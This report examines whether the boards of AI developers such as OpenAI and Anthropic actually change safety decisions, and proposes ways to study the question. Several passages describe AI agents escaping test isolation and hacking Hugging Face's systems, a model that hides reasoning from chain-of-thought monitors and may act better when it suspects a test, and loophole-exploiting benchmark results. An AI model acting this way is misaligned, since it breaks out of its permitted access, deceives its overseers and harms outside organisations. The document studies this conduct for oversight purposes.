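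A less flattering explanation is that the two sides were fighting over control of the board. Toner had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with its rival Anthropic's, and Altman had reportedly tried to get her removed. The directors may have acted when they did partly because they expected to lose their majority. This explanation is compatible with the others, since a chief executive who misleads directors may also want to replace them.

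Altman ended up in a stronger position. He regained his board seat in March 2024, and Microsoft received a non-voting observer role, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Another dismissal is probably less likely now, because future directors will know what happened to those who dismissed him.

A board order to delay a release might be more likely to survive staff opposition than the dismissal of a chief executive. Employees who would resign to save a popular chief executive would probably not resign over a two-month delay to a model. In that respect, the power of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee to halt a release may be more useful than the power to dismiss Altman.

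### Warnings that did not reach the top

The committee's first big public test came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The AI agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' involvement on July 21 and called the incident unprecedented.

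OpenAI staff saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach. An internal team noticed in late May that models in testing were reaching the open internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. On-call staff investigated and decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

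People far below the board made the decision on June 27, which may have been the best chance to prevent the attack. It is unclear whether any director knew about the alert. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not recognize the significance of the early signs. Those leaders could hardly have explained the danger to the committee.

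The power to halt a release would not have helped much either, because the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The committee can also require other safety measures, and could in theory have demanded stricter isolation for risky tests, but it would have had to know that the existing isolation was failing.

After the incident, OpenAI said that it was investigating "with oversight from" the committee and regularly briefing it on new security controls, which were slowing down research. It also planned to review the results with the committee at the end of the investigation. These statements don't show whether the committee asked hard questions and demanded changes or only listened to presentations.

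OpenAI also brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, which published a 91-page analysis. But OpenAI asked them to examine only events from July 7 to July 13, after the warnings in May and June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The groups could therefore study how the agents behaved during the attack, but OpenAI was mostly left to examine for itself why it had missed the warnings. A committee overseeing the review could reasonably have asked for a longer period.

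### Who paused the training?

OpenAI made several costly safety decisions over the next two months. Most of them concerned Astra, a new family of models with much stronger cyber abilities.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who explained it in public |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Pause any work on Astra that does not yet meet new security requirements | The company, in an unsigned post |
| August 18 | Announce a two-week pause in some training and keep the largest planned run on hold | Executives, including Mia Glaese, head of research |
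| September 3 | Release GPT-6 Astra, with limited access to its most advanced cyber features | The company, in unsigned posts |
| September 25 | Pause training of the newest models | The company and Altman |
| September 28 | Shelve the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems |

The August 7 decision followed tests that had surprised the company. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for stronger safeguards at that level, even during development, so managers following company policy would have had to do something similar whatever the committee thought.

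The July attack was also an obvious cause of the longer training pause. Business Standard's *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*, a Reuters report, notes that the company did not answer questions about when the two weeks had begun. Glaese told reporters that OpenAI was committed to higher safety standards even when they slowed its development, according to Outlook Business's *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*.

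Outlook Business also reports that, under a new rule, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and staff should pause the work if they can't establish in that time that a serious warning is false. The on-call staff who were able to let the test continue on June 27 would now need a good reason not to stop it.

No board could make such a decision itself, because it could not meet within half an hour. Directors can insist on a rule like this, check whether staff follow it, and protect its budget. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring required extra computing power equal to about 20% of that used to run the models it watched, an expense managers might later be tempted to cut. If the committee demanded the rule or the spending, that would be a real achievement, but OpenAI has not said where either idea came from.

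The September pause is the most ambiguous of these decisions. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28, after putting new requirements in place, but stopped training its newest models less than a month later. Mint's *OpenAI pauses AI training, launches ‘extensive’ review after multiple rogue agent incidents* reports that more cases of unauthorized behavior by the company's agents had come to light that week. The August requirements may have been inadequate. But some of the newly discovered cases may have happened before August, in which case the second pause is better evidence of how long it took to find them than of whether the requirements worked.

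### Releasing one Astra and shelving the next

There were good arguments for and against releasing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving an assigned task. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It initially limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reports.

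But Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI watches for misbehavior partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information there and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. The good test results are therefore a little less reassuring, because a model that can hide its reasoning might behave better when it suspects a test.

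A director could reasonably have voted either way on releasing Astra given this evidence, which makes the case a better test of a board than one where everyone agrees the model is dangerous. OpenAI's committee had the power to halt the release and did not use it. It may have agreed with the managers, made the limits on cyber features a condition of the release, or accepted a decision that was already made. OpenAI does not mention the committee in its three posts about Astra.

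The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra looks more like the kind of decision a safety committee exists to make. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed, one day before its annual developers' conference, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The timing was awkward, but the decision may have been less disruptive than it seems. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI had introduced two other models the week before and planned to release more soon. The article quotes Jain on the company's "extremely high bar" for models that it ships to users, but it quotes no one from the board.

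Jain's role as spokesperson is weak evidence that managers made the decision, because companies usually have executives explain safety decisions, even those a board has forced on them. Under OpenAI's procedures, the chief executive or his delegate decides on releases unless the committee steps in, so managers would normally be the ones to shelve a model.

The committee may also influence decisions without issuing an order. Its chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press that it can request delays until certain safeguards are in place (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. If managers expect the committee to object, they may withdraw a model before it does, so a lack of halted releases would not show whether the committee is effective.

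Suppose a company with an active committee would shelve a model like GPT-6.1 Astra 30% of the time, and a company with a passive one would do so 20% of the time, because managers sometimes shelve models on their own. These numbers are invented, but the gap between them seems plausible. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the committee was active should raise that to only 60% after learning that the company had shelved the model.

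The evidence also doesn't show whether Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September, influenced OpenAI's decision to shelve Astra's successor. He announced his appointment on September 9, after Astra's release and less than three weeks before OpenAI shelved the successor. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) puts the overall risk of humans permanently losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, so he would presumably be willing to support a delay. But more evidence of rogue agents also emerged in September, and that could have changed managers' minds without him. Christiano himself thinks the world should judge OpenAI by behavior and results that outsiders can verify, and they can't yet verify his effect on the committee.

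### The October dismissals

Directors depend on employees who are willing to tell them about dangers. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood.

Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much" to outside safety organizations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a republished NPR report. Korbak said the only reason OpenAI gave him was how he had communicated with METR, and that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI dismissed her for having access to an executive's email. She said she had needed the access for her work and had asked the company to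 remove it.

OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. Its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the fired researchers had described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They also said the company was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

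The researchers addressed their reply to the Safety and Security Committee and two other safety bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny sharing anything outside the mandates of their jobs. They argue that policies on working with outsiders were still being written during the investigation, so conduct that was normal one month became grounds for dismissal the next. They ask OpenAI to keep working with independent evaluators and to set clear rules for staff who deal with them.

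Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not described the alleged breach in any detail. The company had a similar dispute with another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom it dismissed in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Aschenbrenner says the leak was a pretext and that OpenAI actually dismissed him for taking security concerns to the board.

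Two such disputes involving OpenAI are weaker evidence of retaliation than they seem. Researchers who work with outside evaluators regularly handle sensitive information and talk to outsiders. They therefore have more chances than most employees to break a confidentiality rule, including by accident, and some would probably be dismissed even at a company that welcomed criticism.

Whatever OpenAI's motives, an employee who believes that talking to METR is dangerous will probably talk to METR less, and may be wary of talking to directors too. According to the letter, Balesni had been in touch with board members about an agreement between companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. A chief executive can't filter that kind of direct contact between researchers and directors. The letter also mentions rumors about a shared board-level memo, an accusation that the researchers say nobody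 at OpenAI had raised with them.

The committee is better placed than the public to find out what happened, because it could ask for the investigation file and ask METR what Korbak had shared. Neither the letter nor the research leaders' statement shows whether the committee reviewed the dismissals beforehand or looked into them afterwards. If it learned of them only from the press, that would suggest its oversight does not extend to the people it relies on for information.

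### Anthropic and its trustees

Anthropic has faced similar decisions with a different kind of board. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, and dropped a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

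The board probably took part in this decision. Under earlier versions of the policy, any change needed the board's approval, and the board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust first. If Anthropic followed that procedure, the directors approved this change when they could have blocked it. The Trust had not yet chosen a majority of the board, so the decision does not show what a Trust-elected majority would do.

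Approving the change also wasn't clearly a failure of oversight. Directors who cared only about safety could have approved it because a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. However, the pledge was meant to bind Anthropic when pausing would hurt the company, which is when a company is most likely to find convincing reasons not to pause.

The Trust appears to have contributed to a more cautious decision. The Financial Times reported that trustees had encouraged Anthropic to restrict access to Mythos Preview. This is the clearest reported case in 2026 of an oversight body influencing an AI developer's decision. The trustees had no power over releases, so they must have relied on persuasion or on managers knowing that the trustees choose directors.

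The trustees' encouragement does not show that they changed the decision. If Anthropic's managers already wanted to restrict the model, the trustees were agreeing with them. It would help to know whether the managers had first proposed a wider release.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April. By the end of August it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. This response resembles OpenAI's in August, even though the trustees who choose most of Anthropic's board have no financial interest in the company, while the foundation that chooses OpenAI's board has a stake in OpenAI worth billions. It is unclear what part, if any, the directors played in Anthropic's response.

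### Meta, Google and xAI

Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. He is Meta's chief executive, chair and controlling shareholder, so he did not need anyone else's support for the delay. His directors may have recommended it, but they could not have forced it on him for long. The delay shows that a founder with full control can choose caution, at least when doing so is not very costly. But there is little sign that other investors wanted the model out sooner, so it does not show that he needed that control. In the same remarks, Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

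Google restricted early access to its Gemini 4 Argon model when it announced the model on September 30. Its parent company, Alphabet, has an independent chair and a majority of independent directors. The restriction doesn't show that the board acted on safety, because companies also limit access to new models when they are short of computing power or want to fix problems before a full launch. Separating these reasons would require knowing what Alphabet's directors discussed.

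xAI's best-known change came under pressure from outside. In January 2026 it restricted the editing of images of real people with its Grok chatbot, after users had produced large numbers of sexualized pictures without the subjects' consent. Regulators in several countries had opened investigations or threatened action by then, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot. Those pressures are enough to explain the change, whatever the directors thought. By then, many people had already been harmed, so even a board that had ordered the restriction would have acted too late for them.

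### Telling boards and managers apart

The dismissal of Altman is the only clear case of a board overruling management at one of these companies, and it was reversed after four days. That decision was about who should be chief executive. There is no public case of a board or safety committee stopping a model that managers wanted to release.

The clearest case of people acting without the board is the June 27 decision by on-call staff to let OpenAI's evaluation continue. There is no indication that they consulted a director. Meta's delay is a similar case, since Zuckerberg had the final say whether or not he asked the board for advice.

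The trustees reportedly had some influence on the restriction of Mythos Preview, but there is no evidence that they changed the outcome. It is still impossible to tell whether boards were responsible for OpenAI's pauses, the terms of Astra's release, the shelving of Astra's successor, Google's restrictions or Anthropic's response to its July incidents, because managers in each case had their own reasons to be careful.

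A little more disclosure would make many of these cases easier to classify. OpenAI could publish when Kolter's committee first heard about a problem, what managers proposed then, and whether their plan changed afterwards. This wouldn't reveal how any safeguard works. Even if the committee released the information a year late, when it would no longer affect a launch, outsiders would still learn whether the committee had ever changed anything.

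## Could a study of AI developers show that board structure matters?

Comparing developers' boards with their scores in a published safety rating is a quick but limited way to test whether board structure matters, because the ratings partly grade governance itself and there are very few companies to compare. At first glance, developers that separate the roles of chief executive and chair seem to score higher.

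### Boards and safety scores

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates nine companies. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public evidence up to June 3, 2026, and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms, and governance and accountability. The overall score, from 0 to 4.3, is the unweighted average of the six grades, so governance makes up one-sixth of it.

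*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies only on their safety frameworks, the policies in which developers describe how they will handle catastrophic risks. It uses 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas, one of which is risk governance, which includes audits, risk officers and board oversight.

The table gives both ratings for the six developers described earlier. The last column is the average of the three areas other than governance. A dash means the index does not cover the company.

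| Company | Index score | Index governance grade | Framework score | Framework governance score | Framework score without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | 34% | 49% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 33% | 35% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C− | 20% | 11% | 23% |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 21% | 15% | 23% |
| Microsoft | – | – | 18% | 24% | 16% |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 16% | 16% | 16% |

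Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet each have a chair who is not the chief executive, while Meta and Microsoft do not. All three score higher than Meta in the index. Their framework scores average 29%, compared with 19.5% for Meta and Microsoft.

Most of this gap depends on how the researcher defines a separate chair. If the chair must also be independent, Anthropic moves to the other group, because its chair, Daniela Amodei, is an executive. The gap in framework scores then falls from 9.5 percentage points to about 2. The timing is also wrong, because the description of Anthropic's board dates from November 2026, after both ratings.

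Agreement between the two ratings would be weaker confirmation than it seems, because they overlap. Stelling and most of her co-authors worked at SaferAI, a research non-profit, and the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for one of its index's six areas. The ratings disagree about Meta, which scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind on its framework but much lower in the index. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only written commitments, where Meta was more explicit, while other ratings also count published safety research, for example.

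### When governance is part of the score

Suppose a company creates a trust like Anthropic's but tests and releases its models as before. If the experts raise its governance grade from D to B (1 to 3 points), its overall index score rises by 0.33, almost as much as the gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores. A study would then find that companies with trusts are safer, but only because the experts had given credit for the trust.

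Removing governance from the score makes a difference. OpenAI overtakes Anthropic on framework scores, and Meta draws level with Google DeepMind.

But some judgments about boards would remain. The index also assesses governance when it grades safety frameworks, and one criticism of Meta's framework was that it gave the board no power over releases. The experts know which company they are grading, so an expert who admires Anthropic's Trust might grade its other practices a little more generously.

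The index's governance grade is also of little use for comparing boards. Three of its four indicators are about whistleblowing. The fourth is about company structure, but the experts' evidence sheet describes Google DeepMind and Meta in almost the same way, as for-profit companies. It does not mention Alphabet's independent chair or Mark Zuckerberg's voting control.

A more useful part of the whistleblowing evidence is the Future of Life Institute's check on whether staff had a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, such as a direct line to a board committee. The institute gave OpenAI and Google 10 out of 10 and Anthropic 0, although Anthropic had the best governance grade overall. A board with such a channel is more likely to hear about a danger that executives would prefer to hide.

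Both ratings mostly measure safety processes. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well for setting danger thresholds that are too high to catch anything. A company could also break its promises, and they note that xAI released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had led people to expect. The index counts some reported harms, but its evidence ends in early June 2026, before OpenAI and Anthropic, the two highest-rated companies, both disclosed in July that their models had broken into other organizations' systems.

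### Seven companies, 35 arrangements

If seven developers were ranked perfectly on safety and three of them had some board feature, there would be (7 × 6 × 5) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 35 ways to choose which three had it. If the feature has no effect and companies acquire it at random, every choice is equally likely. The probability that the three would take the top three places by luck is then 1/35, or about 0.029.

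Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. The perfect result passes this test. If the three companies came first, second and fourth, the probability would be 2/35, or 0.057, which counts both that result and the perfect one. A single company out of place would therefore be enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

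Even if the three companies ranked highest, the result would pass the 0.05 threshold only if the researcher had decided in advance to test only for a benefit. A researcher who would also have reported harm if the three had come last must count that arrangement too, which doubles the probability to 0.057.

The real comparison is weaker, because only five of the developers are known to have either a separate chair or a combined chair and CEO. Three of the five have separate chairs. There are 10 possible sets of ranks for those three, so even if they took the top three places, the probability of that happening by chance would be 0.10. On framework scores, they rank first, second and fourth, and a result at least that strong would occur by chance 20% of the time.

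A study this small would also usually miss a feature that works. Suppose companies draw lots for each place in the ranking of seven, starting at the top. A company with the feature has three tickets and a company without it has one, so it beats any particular company without the feature 75% of the time. The probability that the three companies with the feature take the top three places is:

9/13 × 6/10 × 3/7 ≈ 0.18

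So the study would find a significant benefit only 18% of the time, even though the feature made a large difference.

A researcher could also find a false benefit by testing many features. If ten unrelated features have no effect and each is shared by three of the seven companies, the chance that at least one matches the ranking perfectly is about 25%. Independent chairs, safety committees, founder control, board size and directors' expertise would already be five features to test.

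Adding more companies makes the sample harder to compare. The index also covers Mistral in France and three Chinese developers, which operate under different laws, and the framework ratings include companies such as Nvidia, whose main business is chips. Using several editions of a rating does not help much either. The index is in its fourth edition, but a company's four scores are not independent tests of its board if the board has barely changed.

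### Founders, staff and shared shocks

A study of AI developers would face selection bias, because whatever leads a company to choose a particular board structure may also affect its safety. For example, a founder who worries about catastrophe may give power to an outside trust and also hire a large safety team, and the company might be just as safe without the trust. This bias would be hard to remove because a founder's attitude to risk is difficult to measure. A researcher could use public statements, but founders have commercial reasons to sound careful.

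The effect of a structure is also hard to separate from the effect of the people in it. Kevin Frazier, the law scholar interviewed by Stokel-Walker, called the choice of Anthropic's trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." If Anthropic does well, its trustees may deserve the credit, and another company that copied the Trust with different trustees might do badly. Only one of the six developers has such a trust, so comparing them cannot show whether the structure or the trustees made the difference.

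The developers also influence each other. Paul Christiano, for example, may have brought ideas from Anthropic's Trust to OpenAI's safety committee. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause, in some cases because competitors might not pause. If one company's decision led to the others, a study that counted these as four independent decisions would overstate its evidence.

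Outside events can distort a comparison between developers if they affect some more than others. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. Anthropic and OpenAI were two of the three companies with separate chairs, so a researcher studying that summer could easily have credited their boards with caution that the government had imposed.

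### Incidents that companies do not report

Measuring safety by counting incidents would avoid including a grade for the board in the outcome, but developers discover many of the incidents themselves and decide which to publish. Suppose one company has 10 incidents and reports 80% of them, while another has 20 and reports 20%. The public would see 8 incidents at the first company and 4 at the second, so the second would appear safer even though it had twice as many incidents.

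This would be a serious problem for a study of boards, because a good board might insist on more reporting. If the second company appointed independent directors who cut its incidents from 20 to 15 but raised the reporting rate to 80%, its published count would triple from 4 to 12, and the reform would appear to have made the company much less safe.

Developers vary widely in how much they disclose. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) describes an index by researchers at Stanford and other universities that measures how much companies publish about their main models. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95 out of 100 and xAI scored 14. The average fell from 58 to 40 in a year. The real decline in openness may be smaller, because the researchers had added questions and companies.

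A secretive company tends to look good in a count of incidents but bad in the AI Safety Index, where answering the institute's survey is one of the indicators. Using both measures would not necessarily correct the error, because a researcher would not know how much secrecy had affected either result.

An outside auditor could estimate the share of incidents each company reports by searching a random sample of its records. If the auditor found five incidents at each company, and the first had reported four of its five but the second only one, the estimated reporting rates would be 80% and 20%. Dividing the published counts by these rates gives 8 / 0.8 = 10 incidents at the first company and 4 / 0.2 = 20 at the second, which are the true numbers. In practice, estimates from only five incidents would be rough, and the auditor could not find incidents that the company had failed to record.

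### Departures and legal thresholds

When a director leaves unexpectedly, the board changes for reasons that may have nothing to do with safety. Researchers could check whether the company became more or less careful afterwards. They would need the date of each departure, the true reason for it, and a measure of safety taken often enough to show a change before a replacement arrived.

Sudden deaths of directors are too rare for a study of AI developers to rely on them soon. Nguyen and Nielsen found 229 at US companies over 14 years. If those came from about 3,000 companies, six AI developers could expect one roughly every 30 years. Resignations are more common, but a director may resign because of a safety problem, in which case the company would have had trouble even if the director had stayed. Departures due to illness or a move to a government job would make a better test.

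Another design would compare companies just above and just below the size at which a law starts to apply. Suppose a law required an independent safety committee at developers with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. A company with $1.01 billion should be much like one with $990 million, so a difference in safety between the two groups could reasonably be attributed to the committee. Researchers would need precise revenue figures and comparable safety data from both groups.

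The largest developers would be far above such a threshold, with few or no companies just below it to compare them with. Smaller developers near the threshold might hold back their revenue or split up to avoid the rule. The results would also come from these smaller companies, whose committees might face very different decisions from those at the largest developers. The rule would also have to include a requirement about the board. If it required companies to publish safety policies as well, researchers could not tell which requirement had made the difference.

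### One company before and after

Comparing a developer with itself over time controls for factors that do not change, such as its founders' long-held views. Researchers could compare safety practices before and after Christiano joined OpenAI's committee, or before and after Anthropic's Trust gained the power to choose most of the company's directors.

A study would need a measure that a developer had recorded in the same way for years. One candidate is whether outside testing finishes before staff start using a new model widely. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some of its external testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. If a board committee required testing to finish earlier, the change should be visible in the dates.

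The main weakness of such a study is that much else changes at an AI developer within a few months. Suppose the average time between a model's first safety test and its release rises from 20 days to 35 after a board reform. At a similar company with no reform, it rises from 20 to 30, perhaps because both companies' models have become more dangerous. In a difference-in-differences comparison, the estimated effect of the reform is the extra 5 days. But if the gap between the companies often moved by 8 days in earlier years, a 5-day change could easily be due to chance.

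Longer delays might not mean greater safety either. A company could take 35 days because its testers were overworked, or because it was waiting for a marketing event.

### Following a release through the board papers

A more direct approach would be to compare what managers planned before the board became involved with what they did afterwards. Suppose a launch plan dated June 1 proposes giving every customer a new model. On June 8, the safety committee sees the test results and rejects the plan, and on June 10 managers limit the model to a few testers. If no new test results or outside pressure arrived in between, this one case would be good evidence that the committee changed the decision.

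Researchers would need dated launch plans, the papers sent to the board, the minutes and a record of any later changes. Some of these records should already exist. When Stelling and colleagues assessed it, Anthropic's framework committed the company to sharing summaries of test results with the board and the Trust. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group should have records too, but they may have gaps because executives can decide without the group.

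This design depends less on the number of companies. If six developers each made five major releases a year, researchers would have 90 release plans to examine after three years. Six boards would still be too few to show which structure is best. But if the boards had changed none of the plans, arguments about who should sit on boards would seem much less important. If one board had changed ten plans and the others none, researchers could look closely at what made that board different.

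Lawyers may write the minutes with future lawsuits in mind, and the most important conversation may have been an unrecorded phone call. Managers who expect the committee to object may submit a cautious plan from the start, which would hide the committee's influence. Interviews could reveal some of this. Companies might release only the cases that make them look good, so researchers would need to see every major decision in a given period, including decisions about models that never reached the public.

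### Letting outsiders measure the result

Even when board papers show that a committee changed a plan, researchers need other evidence to tell whether the change made anyone safer. Outside evaluators could test the model twice, once with the safeguards managers first proposed and once with those the committee demanded. If attacks succeeded 12% of the time against the first set and 3% against the second, the committee's changes would have cut the attack success rate by three-quarters in that test.

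Some outside measurement already exists. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the safety company Gray Swan has launched a tracker that covers 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often models exploit loopholes to score well without doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for two Anthropic models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

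A researcher could easily mistake these gaps for effects of board structure. On another test, which hid malicious instructions in material the models had to read, two other Google models did best. Attackers took control of them less than 3% of the time within 15 attempts. So Google could come near the bottom or at the top, depending on which model and which test the researcher chose. To make a fair comparison, the researcher would need to choose both in advance. Companies might also train their models to pass well-known tests without making them safer in ordinary use, so evaluators would need to keep some tests secret.

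The evaluator may also have ties to a developer. Zico Kolter is Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, and he chairs OpenAI's safety committee. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, and nothing in the results suggests favoritism. But if researchers used these evaluations to judge whether OpenAI's committee works, Kolter would have helped produce the evidence about his own performance.

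### What companies would have to disclose

Tracing release decisions and combining them with outside tests is most likely to give a useful answer within a few years, because it can use decisions that companies are already making. The other designs depend on rare departures, a suitable law or a long record of consistent data. Speed may matter, since Christiano thinks AI could fully automate AI research in anywhere from several months to several years. A comparison within one company could add evidence if the company starts recording its data before the next board change.

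For this to work, developers would have to give researchers:

- the launch plan for every major model as it stood before the board or safety committee saw it, and every later version;
- the test results and warnings that directors received, with dates, and what they asked managers to change;
- all incidents and near misses under a fixed definition, along with how heavily people used the models, so that a popular model does not look dangerous only because it is popular;
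- access for an auditor to a random sample of internal records, to estimate how many incidents the company missed or left out;
- the date of each change to the board, with the reason for it.

Companies could let researchers read the most sensitive documents under a confidentiality agreement instead of publishing them. The researchers could then publish only the sequence of events and the totals, without details that would help an attacker. The agreement would have to let them report unwelcome findings, and developers have been reluctant to promise that. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined committed the company to letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

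## Is there a case for board reform without causal evidence?

Nobody has shown that changing an AI developer's board would make its models safer, or that the present boards are safe, so keeping a board unchanged also means relying on an untested arrangement. Governments and companies have to choose without causal evidence, and some already have.

### What laws and agreements ask of boards

Most of the rules written for AI developers are about procedures and disclosure, not about who sits on the board.

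| Text | What it asks of a company | Would this change who sits on the board? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Define who oversees severe risks, such as a board committee or another independent body, and who in management monitors them | No |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, and share employees' anonymous warnings with officers and directors every quarter | No |
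| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state | No |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Undergo annual independent audits from 2028 | No |
| White House Accord | Set up internal controls, bring in an outside auditor, and give oversight to an independent board committee | Only the committee |
| OpenAI's terms with two attorneys general | Keep a safety committee that can halt releases, and have a majority of independent directors | Yes |

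None of these requirements limits a founder's votes or separates the chair from the chief executive. The EU code is voluntary, but following it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

OpenAI is the only company here with a special rule about its directors. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware require most of them to be independent. The board itself judges whether a director's relationships compromise independence, as boards do under the stock exchanges' rules.

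SB 53 could help directors without changing who sits on the board. If an employee warns anonymously about a model, the directors should hear of it within a quarter, even if the chief executive would prefer that they didn't. But the company may have released the model by then.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes closest to a general rule about boards. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it in September 2026. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. Each also promised an independent board committee that hears from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's text.

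Such a committee would no longer depend on the chief executive for information. But the promise does not define "independent" or give the committee the power to stop a release. The Accord also sets no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so a company could choose an auditor who is easy to satisfy.

The Accord is one page long and voluntary. Trump called it "self-policing," according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The signers accepted that it might make sense to turn their promises into law, so stricter rules may follow. A new federal group, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

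That group has already taken a firmer line on security incidents. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide. The group then declared that reporting security incidents and remedying the harm was "not optional" for companies (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*).

### Acting before the evidence is in

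The main argument for reforming boards now is that failing to adopt a useful reform is a much worse mistake than adopting a useless one. A company can abolish a useless safety committee the next year, but if it lacks a useful one and its model helps someone start an epidemic, it can't undo the deaths. That epidemic might also be the clearest evidence that the board was inadequate, so waiting for such evidence could mean reforming too late.

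Reform also looks cheap. A budget of $10 million a year would pay for a small expert staff, and by thezvi's revenue figure, Anthropic took in that much about every 80 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The larger cost is delay, because if a committee held back an important model for a month, the lost sales could be many times its budget.

Board reform could plausibly work by helping directors oversee executives. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) notes that directors rely heavily on what executives tell them, so they need an independent ally inside the company. An internal audit team that reports directly to a board committee could warn directors that staff were skipping safety tests, and the directors could then order changes or replace the chief executive. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) adds that only the board oversees senior managers' decisions.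 Without that oversight, managers may pay too much attention to short-term performance.

However, requiring only a plausible mechanism sets a low standard, because the friendly-boards model provides one for the opposite result. In that model, a chief executive may tell stricter directors less. The case for acting therefore depends on the reform. Giving directors more information is less likely to backfire in this way than appointing stricter directors and leaving the chief executive to inform them.

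### False assurance and missing laws

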